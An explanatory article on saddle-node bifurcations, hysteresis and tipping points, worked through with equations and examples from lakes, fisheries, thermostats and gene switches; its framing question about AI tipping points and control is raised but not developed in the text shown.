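# Saddle-node bifurcations, hysteresis and tipping points, and whether AI systems have them

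## What are a stable equilibrium, a control parameter and a bifurcation?

A saddle-node bifurcation, or fold, is a point at which a slowly changing condition makes a stable state of a system disappear. The system then moves to another state, often a distant one, and may stay there even after the condition returns to its earlier value. Mathematicians have studied these points since the 1880s. Ecologists and climate scientists later used them to explain why clear lakes turn murky and why an ocean current might stop. Popular writing calls them tipping points, but also uses the term for other things. Whether something similar happens with artificial intelligence, in the training of a model, the spread of its use or people's ability to control it, depends on whether those systems have the feedbacks and alternative stable states that the mathematics requires.

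### A rule for how fast a state changes

Take a shallow lake with plants growing on its bed. Let x stand for the amount of vegetation, in arbitrary units, and r for the amount that arrives from outside each year as seeds and plant fragments. The vegetation is the state variable, a quantity that evolves under the lake's own dynamics. The supply from outside is the control parameter, a condition that the lake does not set for itself. Mathematicians write the relation between them as

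dx/dt = f(x; r)

The left side is the rate at which x changes. The right side, f, is a rule that gives this rate for the current values of x and r. The vegetation grows when f is positive and shrinks when it is negative.

A rule with round numbers, made up for illustration and fitted to no real lake, is

dx/dt = x(x − 1)(3 − x) + r

The first term represents a feedback loop in which plants keep the water clear and clear water lets in the light that plants need. *What Do You Mean, 'Tipping Point'?* (van Nes, Arani and colleagues, 2016) describes how this loop operated in the Dutch lake Veluwemeer. Sparse plants cannot keep the water clear and die back, while denser ones spread until they run out of room. Suppose that nothing arrives from outside, so r = 0. With x = 2, the rule gives 2 × 1 × 1, a growth of 2 units a year. With x = 0.5, it gives 0.5 × (−0.5) × 2.5, a loss of about 0.6 units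 a year. The rate is zero only when x is 0, 1 or 3. These values are the equilibria, the states in which the lake stays if nothing disturbs it.

The equilibria respond differently to a small disturbance. If the vegetation rises from 3 to 3.01, its rate of change becomes about −0.06, and if it falls to 2.99, the rate becomes about +0.06. Either way the lake returns to 3, so this equilibrium is stable. The slope of f at x = 3 is about −0.06 divided by 0.01, or −6. At x = 1 the slope is +2, so a small disturbance grows and the equilibrium is unstable. In general, an equilibrium is stable if the slope of f there is negative and unstable if it is positive. The bare lake at x = 0 has a slope of −3, so it is also stable.

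The size of the slope also determines how quickly the state approaches or leaves an equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, the gap between the two changes at a rate equal to the slope times the gap. If the slope is negative, the gap shrinks by the same fraction in each equal stretch of time. Team Ocean's *Linear Stability Analysis*, following Steven Strogatz's textbook, derives the characteristic time, here the recovery time, as one over the size of the slope. For the lush lake this is a sixth of a year, so about 37 per cent of the gap remains two months after a small disturbance and about 14 per cent after four months. The bare lake takes four months to reach 37 per cent. If a change in conditions flattened the slope to −0.06, the recovery time would increase to nearly 17 years.

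### The ball and the landscape

Ecologists often draw such a system as a ball in a landscape. Beisner (2003) uses this picture to distinguish two ways of shifting a community of species from one stable state to another. The ball's position is the state of the system, and the ground slopes down in the direction the state is moving, more steeply where it moves faster. The ball has no momentum, so it stops when it reaches the bottom of a valley. For the lake with r = 0, the landscape has a valley at 0, a ridge at 1 and a deeper valley at 3. Each valley has a basin of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system ends up there. Vegetation below 1 dwindles to nothing and vegetation above 1 settles at 3, so the unstable equilibrium at 1 is the border between the two basins. Having two stable equilibria at the same parameter value is called bistability.

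The ball can change valleys if something pushes it over the ridge. After a storm tears out plants, the lake recovers if 1.1 units remain but becomes bare if only 0.9 do, although the landscape is the same in both cases. The ball can also change valleys if the landscape itself changes. As r rises, the bare valley becomes shallower and the ridge moves towards it. At r of about 0.63, the valley and the ridge meet and vanish, which is called a fold, and the ball rolls into the lush valley.

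### Why the state must be fast and the parameter slow

Before any such threshold, changing r only shifts the equilibria. For example, raising r from 0 to 0.6 moves the lush equilibrium from 3 to about 3.09. Modelers then say the system "follows" or "tracks" its equilibrium, which makes sense only if r changes slowly compared with how fast the system returns to equilibrium.

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues work out that condition in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011). In the simplest case, the equilibrium moves at a steady speed and the state lags behind it by that speed divided by the recovery rate. If the rise in r is spread over ten years, the lush equilibrium moves by about 0.009 units a year. The recovery rate is 6 per year, so the lag is less than 0.002 units, which is far too small to notice. If the whole rise happened in one afternoon, the vegetation would still be at 3 that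 evening, and the equilibrium would not describe the lake's actual state well for some months. The lag does no harm in this example, but it can matter a good deal when a basin boundary is close by.

Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, builds the separation of speeds into the equations. The parameter becomes a second variable, y, that moves at a rate multiplied by a very small number ε:

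x′ = f(x, y), y′ = εg(x, y)

(The dash is shorthand for a rate of change.) As ε shrinks towards zero, the motion splits into two kinds: the state moves quickly to a stable equilibrium while the parameter hardly changes, then slowly follows that equilibrium as the parameter drifts. No real system reaches this limit, and Ashwin and colleagues caution that nothing guarantees a wide enough gap in speeds for any given system, so the gap has to be checked in each case.

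A quantity counts as a parameter if the system's state doesn't affect it, or affects it so slowly or weakly that treating it as fixed causes little error. Nutrients washing into a lake from farmland can be a parameter over a few years, because the lake's plants don't affect how much fertiliser farmers spread. The clarity of the water is part of the system, because the plants change it quickly.

### Bifurcations, with and without a jump

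A bifurcation is a parameter value at which the number or stability of the equilibria changes. Between bifurcations, the valleys and ridges move and change depth, but none appears or disappears. The full theory also covers cycles and more complicated motions.

Many bifurcations involve no jump. In a transcritical bifurcation, two equilibria cross and exchange stability, and neither vanishes. The standard epidemic model has one. Once each case causes more than one new case, the infection-free state becomes unstable, and the lasting level of infection that replaces it grows gradually from zero. The equation x′ = yx − x³ also changes gradually. While y is negative, it has a single stable equilibrium, at x = 0. When y turns positive, that equilibrium becomes unstable and a new stable one appears on either side, at a distance of √y. With y = 0.01, the new states are only 0.1 away from the old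 one, so the system barely moves. Kuehn reserves the term "critical transition" for points at which slow movement along a stable equilibrium gives way to fast movement away from it. A fold in one state variable always meets this definition, but the bifurcation in x′ = yx − x³ does not.

Thresholds in real systems also depend on more than one parameter. The Amazon rainforest's depends on temperature, rainfall, the length of the dry season and the extent of clearing, according to *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, a 2026 synthesis across disciplines by Abrams, Pereira and colleagues. Depending on how these combine, the forest may collapse after losing a fifth of its area or withstand the loss of half. A tipping value for one parameter therefore holds only for particular values of the others.

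### Abruptness, feedback and irreversibility

The phrase "tipping point" usually suggests a change that is abrupt, self-reinforcing and hard to reverse. A jump from one stable state to another at a fold has all three properties, but each also occurs without the others, so finding one is weak evidence for a fold.

Abruptness needs neither feedback nor a second stable state. Consider the rule

dx/dt = r²⁰/(1 + r²⁰) − x

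Here x relaxes towards a target that depends on r alone. The target is 0.11 at r = 0.9, 0.5 at r = 1 and 0.87 at r = 1.1. A modest change in r therefore moves x across most of its range, and a graph of the response is a steep S. But the system has only one stable equilibrium at every value of r, and the slope of f there is always −1, so the recovery time never changes. If r decreases again, x follows the same curve back down. Someone who saw only the rise could easily mistake it for a jump at a fold. To distinguish the two, an observer would have to reverse r slowly, or start the system from different states at the same value of r and see whether they converge.

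Self-reinforcing feedback can also level off. Abrams and colleagues measure its strength by the loop gain g, which is how much further change one unit of change produces after one trip around the loop. If g is above 1, each round of change is larger than the last, as on the ridge in the landscape. If g is below 1, the rounds shrink and the total change is finite, as with Arctic sea ice. By their figures, one degree of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and the darker water then adds 0.3 to 0.5 degrees of regional warming. If that is the gain per round, the original degree grows to between 1.4 and 2 degrees and then stops.

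This may explain an apparent disagreement about sea ice. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) describes the loss of summer sea ice as neither irreversible nor self-amplifying, because the ice area declines in proportion to the forcing. Abrams and colleagues do list a feedback for sea ice, but doubt its threshold and its persistence. Both descriptions are consistent with a feedback loop whose gain is below 1. Most amplifying loops seem to have a gain below 1, since only a small subset can become strong enough to sustain themselves, according to Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023).

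As for irreversibility, a mine worked at a constant pace uses up its ore for good with no feedback and no sudden change.

Other cases have only two of the properties. Kopp and colleagues point out that ice sheet loss is self-amplifying and irreversible but not abrupt on human timescales. Abrams and colleagues judge that smartphone adoption had network feedbacks and lock-in but no sharp threshold. Lenton, in *Tipping positive change*, excludes cases in which a disturbance exceeds what a system can survive. The result may be sudden and permanent, but no self-propelling feedback drives it.

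### How the term came about, and what scientists mean by it

The mathematics of bifurcations and the phrase "tipping point" have separate origins. Henri Poincaré described bifurcations in an 1885 paper on rotating masses of fluid. The phrase came from research on racial segregation in American cities. In October 1957, Morton Grodzins wrote in *Scientific American* of a "tip point", and of property dealers who talked among themselves about "tipping a neighborhood", as Merriam-Webster's *The Racist Origins of 'Tipping Point'* documents. The theory was that white residents would leave quickly once the share of Black residents passed some level. Kopp and colleagues note that even this original example is now disputed because of later evidence.

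Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) popularized the phrase "tipping point", using epidemics as its main image. The phrase reached climate research through a lecture by the climate scientist James Hansen in December 2005, and newspapers took it up before most scientific journals did, as Russill and Nyssa show in *The tipping point trend in climate change communication* (2009). They found only three research papers on climate tipping points from before 2007. All three were about Arctic sea ice, but their criteria varied. One paper's criterion was change that continues after the outside push has ended. Another paper opened with the image of a glass slowly tipped until it falls on its side. Researchers now generally do not count summer sea ice as a tipping point.

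Definitions of a tipping point have since become more varied. Milkoreit, Hodbod and colleagues (2018), in *Defining tipping points for social-ecological systems scholarship*, found 23 features in the definitions given by 71 papers. Only 11 of the papers made serious use of bifurcation mathematics, and none of those came from the social sciences. The main proposed definitions differ in which properties they require.

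| Definition | Abruptness | Self-reinforcing feedback | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| van Nes and colleagues | Accelerating change | Required | Not required |
| Lenton | Small cause, qualitative change | Required, and self-propelling | Not required |
| Milkoreit and colleagues | Required | Required | Required, at least in part |
| UN climate panel (IPCC), quoted by Kopp and colleagues | "Often" | Not mentioned | "Often" |
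| Abrams and colleagues | A threshold, though the change may take millennia | Required, and self-propelling | Persistence required |

Van Nes and colleagues deliberately chose a broad definition. They had found that some authors used the term for the bifurcation and others for the top of the ridge, and they argued that observers of a real runaway change often cannot tell which one the system has crossed. Abrams and colleagues want a stricter test but apply it unevenly. They conclude that the adoption of electric cars has threshold behaviour because its curve is S-shaped. Growth over time is often S-shaped in systems with a single stable state, including any population that multiplies until it runs out of room, so the shape alone cannot establish a threshold.

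For an unfamiliar system, the most workable definition of a tipping point is a threshold beyond which the system's own feedback drives it to a different state. A fold is one kind of tipping point. The definition doesn't specify how fast the change happens or whether reversing the parameter undoes it, so both must be measured in each case.

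## How can a stable equilibrium vanish when a parameter changes smoothly?

The bare state of the lake disappears when the supply of seeds passes about 0.63, yet the rule for the vegetation's growth changes no more abruptly there than at any other supply. The explanation lies in the shape of its graph. Equilibria are the places where the graph of f crosses zero, and a higher r lifts the whole graph. If the graph has a dip that reaches below zero, it crosses zero once on each side of the dip. As r rises, the two crossings move together, meet at the bottom of the dip and are gone. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

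dx/dt = r + x²

Its graph is a parabola whose lowest point is at height r.

### From two equilibria to none

Setting the rate to zero gives x² = −r. If r is negative, there are two equilibria, −√(−r) and +√(−r). The slope of r + x² is 2x, which is negative at the lower equilibrium and positive at the upper one, so the lower one is stable and the upper one is unstable. Small disturbances from the stable equilibrium die out at the rate 2√(−r).

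| r | Stable equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Recovery rate | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.01 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| 0 | The two meet at 0 | The two meet at 0 | 0 | Infinite |
| Above 0 | None | None | – | – |

Because of the square root, the stable equilibrium moves faster as r approaches 0. Raising r from −1 to −0.25 moves it by 0.5, and raising r from −0.25 to 0 moves it by another 0.5. The basin boundary approaches from the other side at the same rate. At r = −0.25, the state returns to equilibrium after an upward push of 0.3, but at r = −0.01 the same push carries it across the boundary. Recovery from smaller pushes also takes longer as r approaches 0. Researchers call this critical slowing down and use it to look for approaching thresholds.

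At r = 0, the rate is x². A state just below zero still moves towards zero, but each halving of the distance now takes twice as long as the one before. Starting from −0.1, the first halving takes 10 time units and the second takes 20. A state just above zero moves away. Once r is positive, the rate is at least r everywhere, so x rises from any starting point. The recovery rate falls continuously to zero, and only where the system ends up changes abruptly.

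### The conditions for a fold

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Saddle-node bifurcation* gives the four conditions that define a fold. At some values of x and r, the rate f and its slope with respect to x are both zero, while the curvature of f in x and the slope of f with respect to r are both nonzero.

Each condition excludes a different outcome. If the slope is not zero, a small change in r only shifts the equilibrium. If the slope and curvature are both zero, the equilibrium can persist. For example, dx/dt = r − x³ has zero slope and curvature at x = 0 when r = 0, but it has a single stable equilibrium, at the cube root of r, for every r. If r has no first-order effect, equilibria can cross instead of vanishing. In dx/dt = x² − r², the equilibria at r and −r cross at r = 0 in a transcritical bifurcation.

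The lake's rule meets all four conditions at x = 0.451 and r = 0.631. Measuring both quantities from that point, with u = x − 0.451 and s = r − 0.631, turns the rule into

du/dt = s + 2.65u² − u³

Near the fold, u³ is much smaller than u², so dropping it leaves a slightly rescaled parabola. The approximation is still good well outside the fold's immediate neighbourhood. At r = 0, it puts the two equilibria at −0.04 and 0.94, compared with true values of 0 and 1.

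The same simplification works for any smooth rule that meets the conditions. Rosales (2004), in *Bifurcations*, justifies it by comparing the sizes of terms. If x is about 0.01 and r is about 0.0001, then x² is also about 0.0001, but terms such as x³ and rx are a hundred times smaller. Rosales also proves that, close enough to the fold, a smooth change in how we measure the state and time removes the smaller terms completely. Mathematicians therefore call r + x² the normal form of the fold. In any kind of system, the square-root law in the table holds near every fold that meets the four conditions.

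Real systems have many state variables, but at a fold, recovery slows to zero along only one direction, and the behaviour along that direction follows the one-variable equation. The name "saddle-node" comes from the two-variable case. If we add the equation dy/dt = −y to the parabola, the stable equilibrium attracts from every side, and mathematicians call it a node. The unstable equilibrium attracts along y but repels along x, like the middle of a saddle.

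### Why folds are typical

To find a fold, we set f and its slope to zero and solve these two equations for x and r. Such a pair of equations usually has isolated solutions, and changing the equations slightly moves a solution without removing it. Rosales checks that this holds for the fold by confirming that a determinant is non-zero. The determinant equals minus the curvature times the effect of the parameter, and both are non-zero by the definition of a fold.

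A transcritical bifurcation must satisfy one more equation, because r must have no effect on f at that point, and there is no third unknown to adjust. A pitchfork bifurcation, where one stable state gives way to two as in x′ = yx − x³, also needs zero curvature. Such coincidences are unlikely unless something about the system enforces them. For the transcritical bifurcation, this is usually an equilibrium that exists at every parameter value. In an epidemic model, for example, zero infections is always an equilibrium because there is nobody to catch the disease from. For the pitchfork, it is a symmetry, such as that of a straight ruler, which can buckle equally well to the left or right when pressed at its ends.

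*Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (Kuehn, 2008) cites a theorem about smooth one-parameter rules with an equilibrium whose recovery rate has reached zero in one direction. Among these rules, those with a fold are "open and dense", which means that a fold survives any sufficiently small change to the rule, and some arbitrarily small change turns any other case into a fold. The theorem concerns how an equilibrium vanishes if it does, and gives no reason to think that a particular system has a second state or a threshold. With two or more variables, an equilibrium can also become unstable without vanishing, when the system begins to oscillate around it.

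### What a small constant input does

The difference between these bifurcations matters in practice because real systems seldom have perfect symmetries or exact zeros. *Advanced Differential Equations* (2020) and *RG Flows and Dynamical Systems* (2021) both examine what happens to a transcritical bifurcation after the addition of a small constant, h:

dx/dt = rx − x² + h

With h = 0, the equilibria are 0 and r, and they cross at r = 0. A nonzero h removes the crossing, and the sign of h determines what replaces it.

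A positive h could represent a steady arrival of infected travellers. With h = 0.01, the stable level of infection is about 0.01 at r = −1, 0.1 at r = 0 and 1.01 at r = 1. The level rises smoothly with r, and no bifurcation remains.

A negative h could represent a fishing fleet that takes a fixed quota from a stock whose growth rate is r. With h = −0.01, equilibria exist only if r is above 0.2 or below −0.2, and each limit is a fold. The lower fold can be ignored because it occurs at a negative number of fish. As r declines from 1 to 0.2, the stable stock shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1. At r = 0.2, the stable equilibrium meets an unstable one and both vanish, and the remaining fish die out. Without the quota, the stock would have shrunk gradually, reaching zero at r = 0. The quota is only 4 per cent of the most that the stock can replace each year at r = 1.

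So the sign of an input that may be too small to measure can determine whether a threshold is gradual or abrupt. But the jump is also small. The stock falls from 0.1 in this example, and from 0.4 if the quota is 16 times as large. Fishing that takes a fixed share of the stock has neither effect, because it leaves zero as an equilibrium and only shifts the transcritical bifurcation to a higher r.

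Adding a constant also splits the pitchfork bifurcation into separate branches. In dx/dt = rx − x³ + 0.01, the upper stable state grows smoothly as r increases. The lower stable state appears separately, together with an unstable one, at a fold near r = 0.09. A system that starts on the upper branch never reaches this fold.

*Averaging theory and catastrophes* (Pereira, Jeffrey and Novaes, 2024) extends the comparison to small, repeating disturbances, such as the seasons. It proves that folds persist under such disturbances, while transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations generally do not. Each equilibrium becomes a small cycle, and a stable and an unstable cycle meet and vanish when the parameter's average passes a threshold close to the original one. A lake whose conditions change with the seasons can therefore have a fold in much the same sense as a lake under constant conditions.

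### The slow passage just beyond the fold

The state does not leap away as soon as r becomes positive. At x = 0 the rate is only r, so if r is tiny the system hardly moves there. The time it needs to pass from far below zero to far above is the sum of the small times dx/(r + x²), which comes to

π/√r

The total time is 31 time units at r = 0.01 and 314 at r = 0.0001. It scales as 1/√r because the slow stretch is about √r wide and the speed there is about r. Half of the total time passes between x = −√r and x = +√r. Kuehn calculates the time only from x = −1 to x = 1, which is 29 and 312 units for the same two values of r, so almost all of the delay occurs near the vanished equilibria.

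Mathematicians call this stretch a bottleneck, or the ghost of the equilibria. *Ghost states underlying spatial and temporal patterns* (2024) defines the ghost as the state at which the system changes most slowly without stopping. According to *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems* (2026), there is growing evidence of ghosts in shallow lakes, nerve cells and other cells.

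A system can therefore cross the threshold long before anything dramatic happens. If the seed supply in the example lake is 0.64, which is 1.4 per cent above the fold, the lake has no bare equilibrium. Yet a bare lake would take about 20 years to fill with plants, and in the middle ten years the vegetation would rise only from 0.40 to 0.51. Someone who surveyed the lake then could easily mistake it for a stable one with sparse vegetation. A small experimental disturbance might not reveal the mistake. During the first half of the passage, the slope of f is still negative, so the disturbed lake drifts back towards its original course.

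The law depends on a smooth, curved dip. Kuehn works out several exceptions. If the dip is flatter, as in r + x⁴, the delay grows faster, and at r = 0.0001 the passage takes about 2,200 time units instead of 314. If the dip is a sharp V, as in r + |x|, the passage from −1 to 1 takes 9 units at r = 0.01 and only 18 at r = 0.0001. With the V, the recovery rate also stays at 1 all the way to the threshold, so recovery does not slow down beforehand. Rules with switches or hard limits can have such kinks.

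### A parameter that keeps rising

So far r has been constant during the passage. Now suppose it rises at a steady rate ε and reaches the fold at time zero, so that r = εt. The bottleneck then widens while the system is still inside it. We can roughly estimate the delay by comparing two times. The parameter takes a time r/ε to rise from the fold to r, and the passage at that value takes about 1/√r. The system leaves the bottleneck when the two times are comparable, which happens when r is about ε^(2/3).

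The exact calculation supplies the number in front. Measuring x in units of ε^(1/3) and time in units of ε^(−1/3) removes ε from the equation:

dX/dT = X² + T

Every steady ramp through a fold therefore follows the same curve at a different scale. Peters, Le Berre and Pomeau (2012), in *Prediction of catastrophes*, solve the equation by writing X as −w′/w, which turns it into

w″ = −Tw

This is the equation of a spring whose stiffness is T. Before the fold the stiffness is negative and w grows. Afterwards the spring pulls w back, so that it peaks at T = 1.019 and reaches zero at T = 2.338. The first of these moments is when X passes zero, and the second is when X becomes infinite. In the original units, x becomes infinite when

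r = 2.338 ε^(2/3)

When r rises at a rate of ε = 0.001, the state is still at −0.073 as r passes the fold. The state reaches zero 10 time units later, at r = 0.010, and shoots upwards after about 23 units, at r = 0.023. With a slower ramp, the jump happens at a value of r closer to the fold, but longer after r passes it. If the ramp is a thousand times slower, the overshoot in r falls a hundredfold, to 0.00023, while the delay grows tenfold, to 234 units.

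*Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2016) gives a formula for the delay at a fold with any curvature. For the lake, the formula implies that if the seed supply rises by 0.006 a year, the vegetation takes off about nine years after the supply passes 0.631, by which time it has reached 0.687. Li and colleagues point out that reversing the parameter fast enough during such a delay can still save the old state.

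*The dynamic saddle-node bifurcation with noise on the slow variable* (Bergeot, Berglund and Zogheib, 2025) proves that weak random noise in the parameter's movement slightly increases the average delay by raising the average parameter value at which the system escapes. With a noise intensity of 0.1 in the rescaled units, this average rises from 2.338 by about 0.004, while individual runs typically differ from the average by about 0.1.

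### Why the equation reaches infinity, and where the system lands

Under dx/dt = x², growth accelerates without limit. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a time unit, from 2 to 4 a quarter and from 4 to 8 an eighth, so x passes every finite value within one unit. The vegetation in a real lake stays finite. The derivation of the normal form left out terms such as x³ because x was small, but x is no longer small during the jump. In the lake's rule, the −u³ term is about 4 per cent of the u² term at u = 0.1 and 38 per cent at u = 1. At u = 2.65 the two cancel, and growth stops. An infinity of this kind shows that the approximation has failed, whether x stands for vegetation or for some measure of AI capability.

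Peters and colleagues add −x³ to the normal form, which limits the jump so that the state lands near x = 1. If the parameter rises at a rate of 0.001, the approach to the fold takes about 1,000 time units, the slow passage around it a few tens, and the jump about one. They devised the model for a solder wire under constant tension, which stretches slowly for a few minutes and then slips within about a second.

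The size of the jump depends entirely on the terms that the normal form omits. The rule dx/dt = r + x² − cx³ has the same fold at r = 0 for any value of c, and the same delay if r is small enough. But just beyond the fold, the system settles near 10 if c is 0.1, near 1 if c is 1, and near 0.1 if c is 10. Even precise measurements near a fold cannot be used to predict whether the jump will be large or small unless they also capture these terms. Under the full rule for the lake, the lake settles at 3.10 after the jump.

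The delay can also affect which state the system ends up in. Engineers sometimes attach a light mass on a spring to a structure to absorb its vibrations, and the strength of the vibration then acts as a slowly rising parameter for the absorber. At a fold, the absorber jumps to another state. If the vibration has passed a certain strength by the time the absorber reaches that state, the vibration keeps growing to nearly its full size. Otherwise, it stays small. Earlier calculations assumed the jump happened exactly at the fold. Bergeot (2025), in *Scaling law for the slow flow of an unstable mechanical system*, included the delay and predicted the limit of the absorber's protection more accurately in simulations of an aircraft wing.

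When a stable state vanishes, some systems can move to any of several others, and changing the parameter very slowly does not guarantee which one they reach. *Scaling Properties of Saddle-Node Bifurcations on Fractal Basin Boundaries* analyses cases where the vanishing state touches a fractal boundary between the basins of other states. Tiny differences in how fast the parameter changes then send the system to different states, and the outcomes keep alternating as the rate is reduced, however slow it becomes.

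## Why does reversing the parameter not restore the old state?

Once the example lake has filled with plants, cutting the seed supply back below 0.631 does not empty it. The bare equilibrium exists again, but the vegetation is near 3, far above the basin boundary, and stays there. The lush state has a fold of its own at a different seed supply, and only beyond that fold does the lake leave it. A more symmetric equation has the same pattern with simpler numbers:

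dx/dt = h + x − x³

Here h is the control parameter. The slope of the right side, 1 − 3x², is zero at x = −0.58 and x = 0.58. The equation has a fold at each of these points, the first at h = 0.385 and the second at h = −0.385. For any h between these two values, the equation has two stable equilibria with an unstable one between them.

### Once around the loop

Suppose that h rises slowly from −1 to 1 and then slowly returns.

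| h | State while h rises | State while h falls |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |

As h rises, x increases gradually from −1.32 to −0.58, where the lower equilibrium vanishes, and then jumps to 1.15. When h falls below 0.385 again, the lower equilibrium reappears together with the unstable one. At h = 0.3 that unstable equilibrium, the basin boundary, is at −0.34, while the system is at 1.13 and nothing carries it across. The system stays on the upper branch until h reaches −0.385, by which time x has declined to 0.58, and then drops to −1.15. To undo the jump, h must therefore fall by 0.77, even if it passed the upper fold only slightly (and stayed there long enough for the jump to happen).

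When the state reaches a fold, it jumps to a different branch, and reversing the parameter does not take it back at the same point. To return, it has to move along the new branch until it reaches the other fold. Grindrod (2026), in *Resilience, Tipping Points, and Hysteresis*, contrasts this with a seesaw, which tips back as soon as someone removes the extra weight.

An observer who finds the system at h = 0 can't tell from h alone whether x is 1 or −1. Seeing that x = 1 gives the observer some information about the system's history. If h has only ever moved slowly and nothing else has disturbed the system, then h was above 0.385 the last time it was outside the range from −0.385 to 0.385. If h has never left that range, x = 1 only reflects where the system started. The observer still can't tell whether h is now rising or falling, because h may have dropped to −0.3 and then come back. The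 observer also can't tell from x = 1 that a second stable state exists, because small disturbances die out at a rate of 2, exactly as they would under dx/dt = 2(1 − x), which has no other equilibrium.

A household thermostat works the same way. In Dennis Bernstein's example in IEEE Control Systems Magazine's *Ask the Experts* (2007), the furnace turns on when the house cools to 68 °F and off when it warms to 72 °F, so at 70 °F it may be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature reached last. Bernstein writes that it depends on whether the temperature is rising or falling, but this is not strictly right, because if someone opens a window at 71 °F while the furnace is running, the temperature falls through 70 °F with the furnace still on.

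Under Grindrod's formal definition of hysteresis, several stable states must coexist over some interval of the parameter, and which one the system settles into must depend on the direction in which the parameter moves. Very slow forward and backward sweeps then give different paths. Bistability alone is not enough, because in dx/dt = rx − x³ + 0.01, from the previous section, slow sweeps that start at a low r never reach the second stable state and so trace the same path in both directions.

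### How the loop closes

Now add a second parameter, k:

dx/dt = h + kx − x³

If k is positive, the term kx makes any departure from zero grow, so k measures the strength of the positive feedback, while −x³ limits the growth. The folds are at x = ±√(k/3), which puts them at

h = ±2(k/3)^(3/2)

This is the half-width of the loop. *Effect of higher-order interactions on tipping cascades on complex networks* (Ghosh and Shrimali, 2025) and *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (2019) use the same formula with general coefficients to set the thresholds of model ice sheets, ocean currents and other systems that can tip one another. The half-width is 2 at k = 3, 0.385 at k = 1 and 0.012 at k = 0.1, and the loop closes at k = 0. On a chart with axes h and k, the two lines of folds meet there at a sharp point called a cusp.

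Below the cusp, the same change in h shifts the equilibrium smoothly and reversibly. With k = −1, raising h from −1 to 1 moves the only equilibrium from −0.68 to 0.68, and lowering h moves it back through the same values.

As k decreases, the loop narrows faster than the jump shrinks. The jump at a fold has size √(3k), so reducing k from 1 to 0.01 shrinks the jump tenfold, from 1.73 to 0.17, but narrows the loop a thousandfold. An experimenter who could not set h finely enough to resolve the loop would see the jump reverse at the same threshold where it occurred.

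With two parameters, the system can also return without a jump. For example, it may start in the upper state with k = 1 and h = 0.1. Lowering k to −1, moving h to −0.1 and then raising k back to 1 takes the state continuously to the lower equilibrium, without h ever coming near −0.385. Temporarily weakening the feedback can therefore replace a large reversal of the original condition.

The cusp belongs to catastrophe theory, which René Thom developed and Christopher Zeeman popularized in the 1970s as an explanation for events ranging from stock-market crashes to social revolutions. Grindrod recounts that the theory had fallen out of favour in economics by the early 1980s, partly because many applications rested on loose analogies and had no measurable variables. The mathematics was sound, but we can't use a cusp to predict how a social system will behave until we specify how to measure x,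 h and k.

### How strong must the feedback be?

A model in Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, ties k to processes that can be measured in a lake. Let x now be the nutrients suspended in the water as algae, which make it murky:

dx/dt = a − bx + c·f(x), with f(x) = xᵖ/(1 + xᵖ)

Nutrients arrive from outside at rate a, and the lake loses them at a rate b per unit. The last term is recycling within the lake. Its curve is S-shaped: recycling is negligible while x is small, increases steeply around x = 1 and then levels off at c. (Scheffer and colleagues let the position of the steep part vary. Here it is fixed at 1.)

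An extra unit of x adds c·f′(x) to recycling, where f′ is the slope of the S-curve, and adds b to losses. If losses increase faster than recycling at every x, the right side of the equation always slopes downwards and crosses zero only once. Two stable states are possible only if

c·f′(x) > b

for some x. The ratio of the two sides is the loop gain that Abrams and colleagues use, so the condition is that the gain must exceed 1 somewhere. Near the steepest point of the curve the model reduces to the cubic, and k is the amount by which c·f′ exceeds b there.

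With p = 4, the steepest slope of f is 1.07, so if b = 1, the recycling strength c must exceed 0.94 for the lake to have more than one equilibrium. With p = 2, the curve is gentler, its steepest slope is 0.65, and c must exceed 1.54. Just below the limit, at c = 0.9 and p = 4, a small increase in the nutrient supply raises x by up to 24 times as much as it would without recycling, but the lake still has a single equilibrium and recovers along the same curve when the supply falls.

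Increasing c further changes how hard the shift is to undo.

| Recycling strength c | Supply at which the lake turns murky | Supply at which it clears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | No jump | No jump |
| 1.4 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.38 | −0.19 |

The supply of nutrients can't be negative, so at c = 2 the lake stays murky even if every inflow stops. The same is true for any c above about 1.75.

### Four ways a change can respond to reversal

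Some changes reverse at the threshold where they began, such as the steep response at c = 0.9 and the epidemic model's transcritical bifurcation. Restoring the old conditions is enough to reverse these changes, though recovery may take time.

Other changes, as with c = 1.4, reverse only after the parameter has gone back well past the value at which they happened. Lowering the supply to just under 0.44 does not restore the old state, and a manager who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the damage was permanent. *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management* (Carpenter, Brock and Hanson, 1999) describes lakes of this kind, which recover only if phosphorus inputs fall to extremely low levels and stay there for a long time.

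A change can also be irreversible because the return fold lies outside the range that the parameter can reach. Carpenter and colleagues report that reducing phosphorus inputs alone cannot restore some lakes. In the vegetated lake of the earlier sections, the lush state would vanish only at a seed supply of −2.11, which is impossible. Morris's *What is Hysteresis?* describes a genetically engineered switch made of two genes whose proteins repress each other. Adding a chemical called IPTG flips the switch at a concentration of about 40 micromolar. In the model, the switch would flip back only at about −1 micromolar, so washing out the chemical does not reset it. The experimenters reset it by heating the cells, which inactivates one of the proteins. A change that cannot be reversed through one parameter may still be reversible through another.

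Finally, a change may be irreversible because a quantity accumulates and never decays. If dx/dt = u, where u is an inflow that can be stopped but not made negative, x rises while u is positive and stays at the level it has reached when u returns to zero. Like the depletion of a mine, this requires neither feedback nor a second stable state. Morris uses the same equation to show that a system can store its past without being hysteretic. A stock that decays very slowly behaves similarly for a long time, but it has a single equilibrium for every inflow and will eventually return to its old level if the inflow does.

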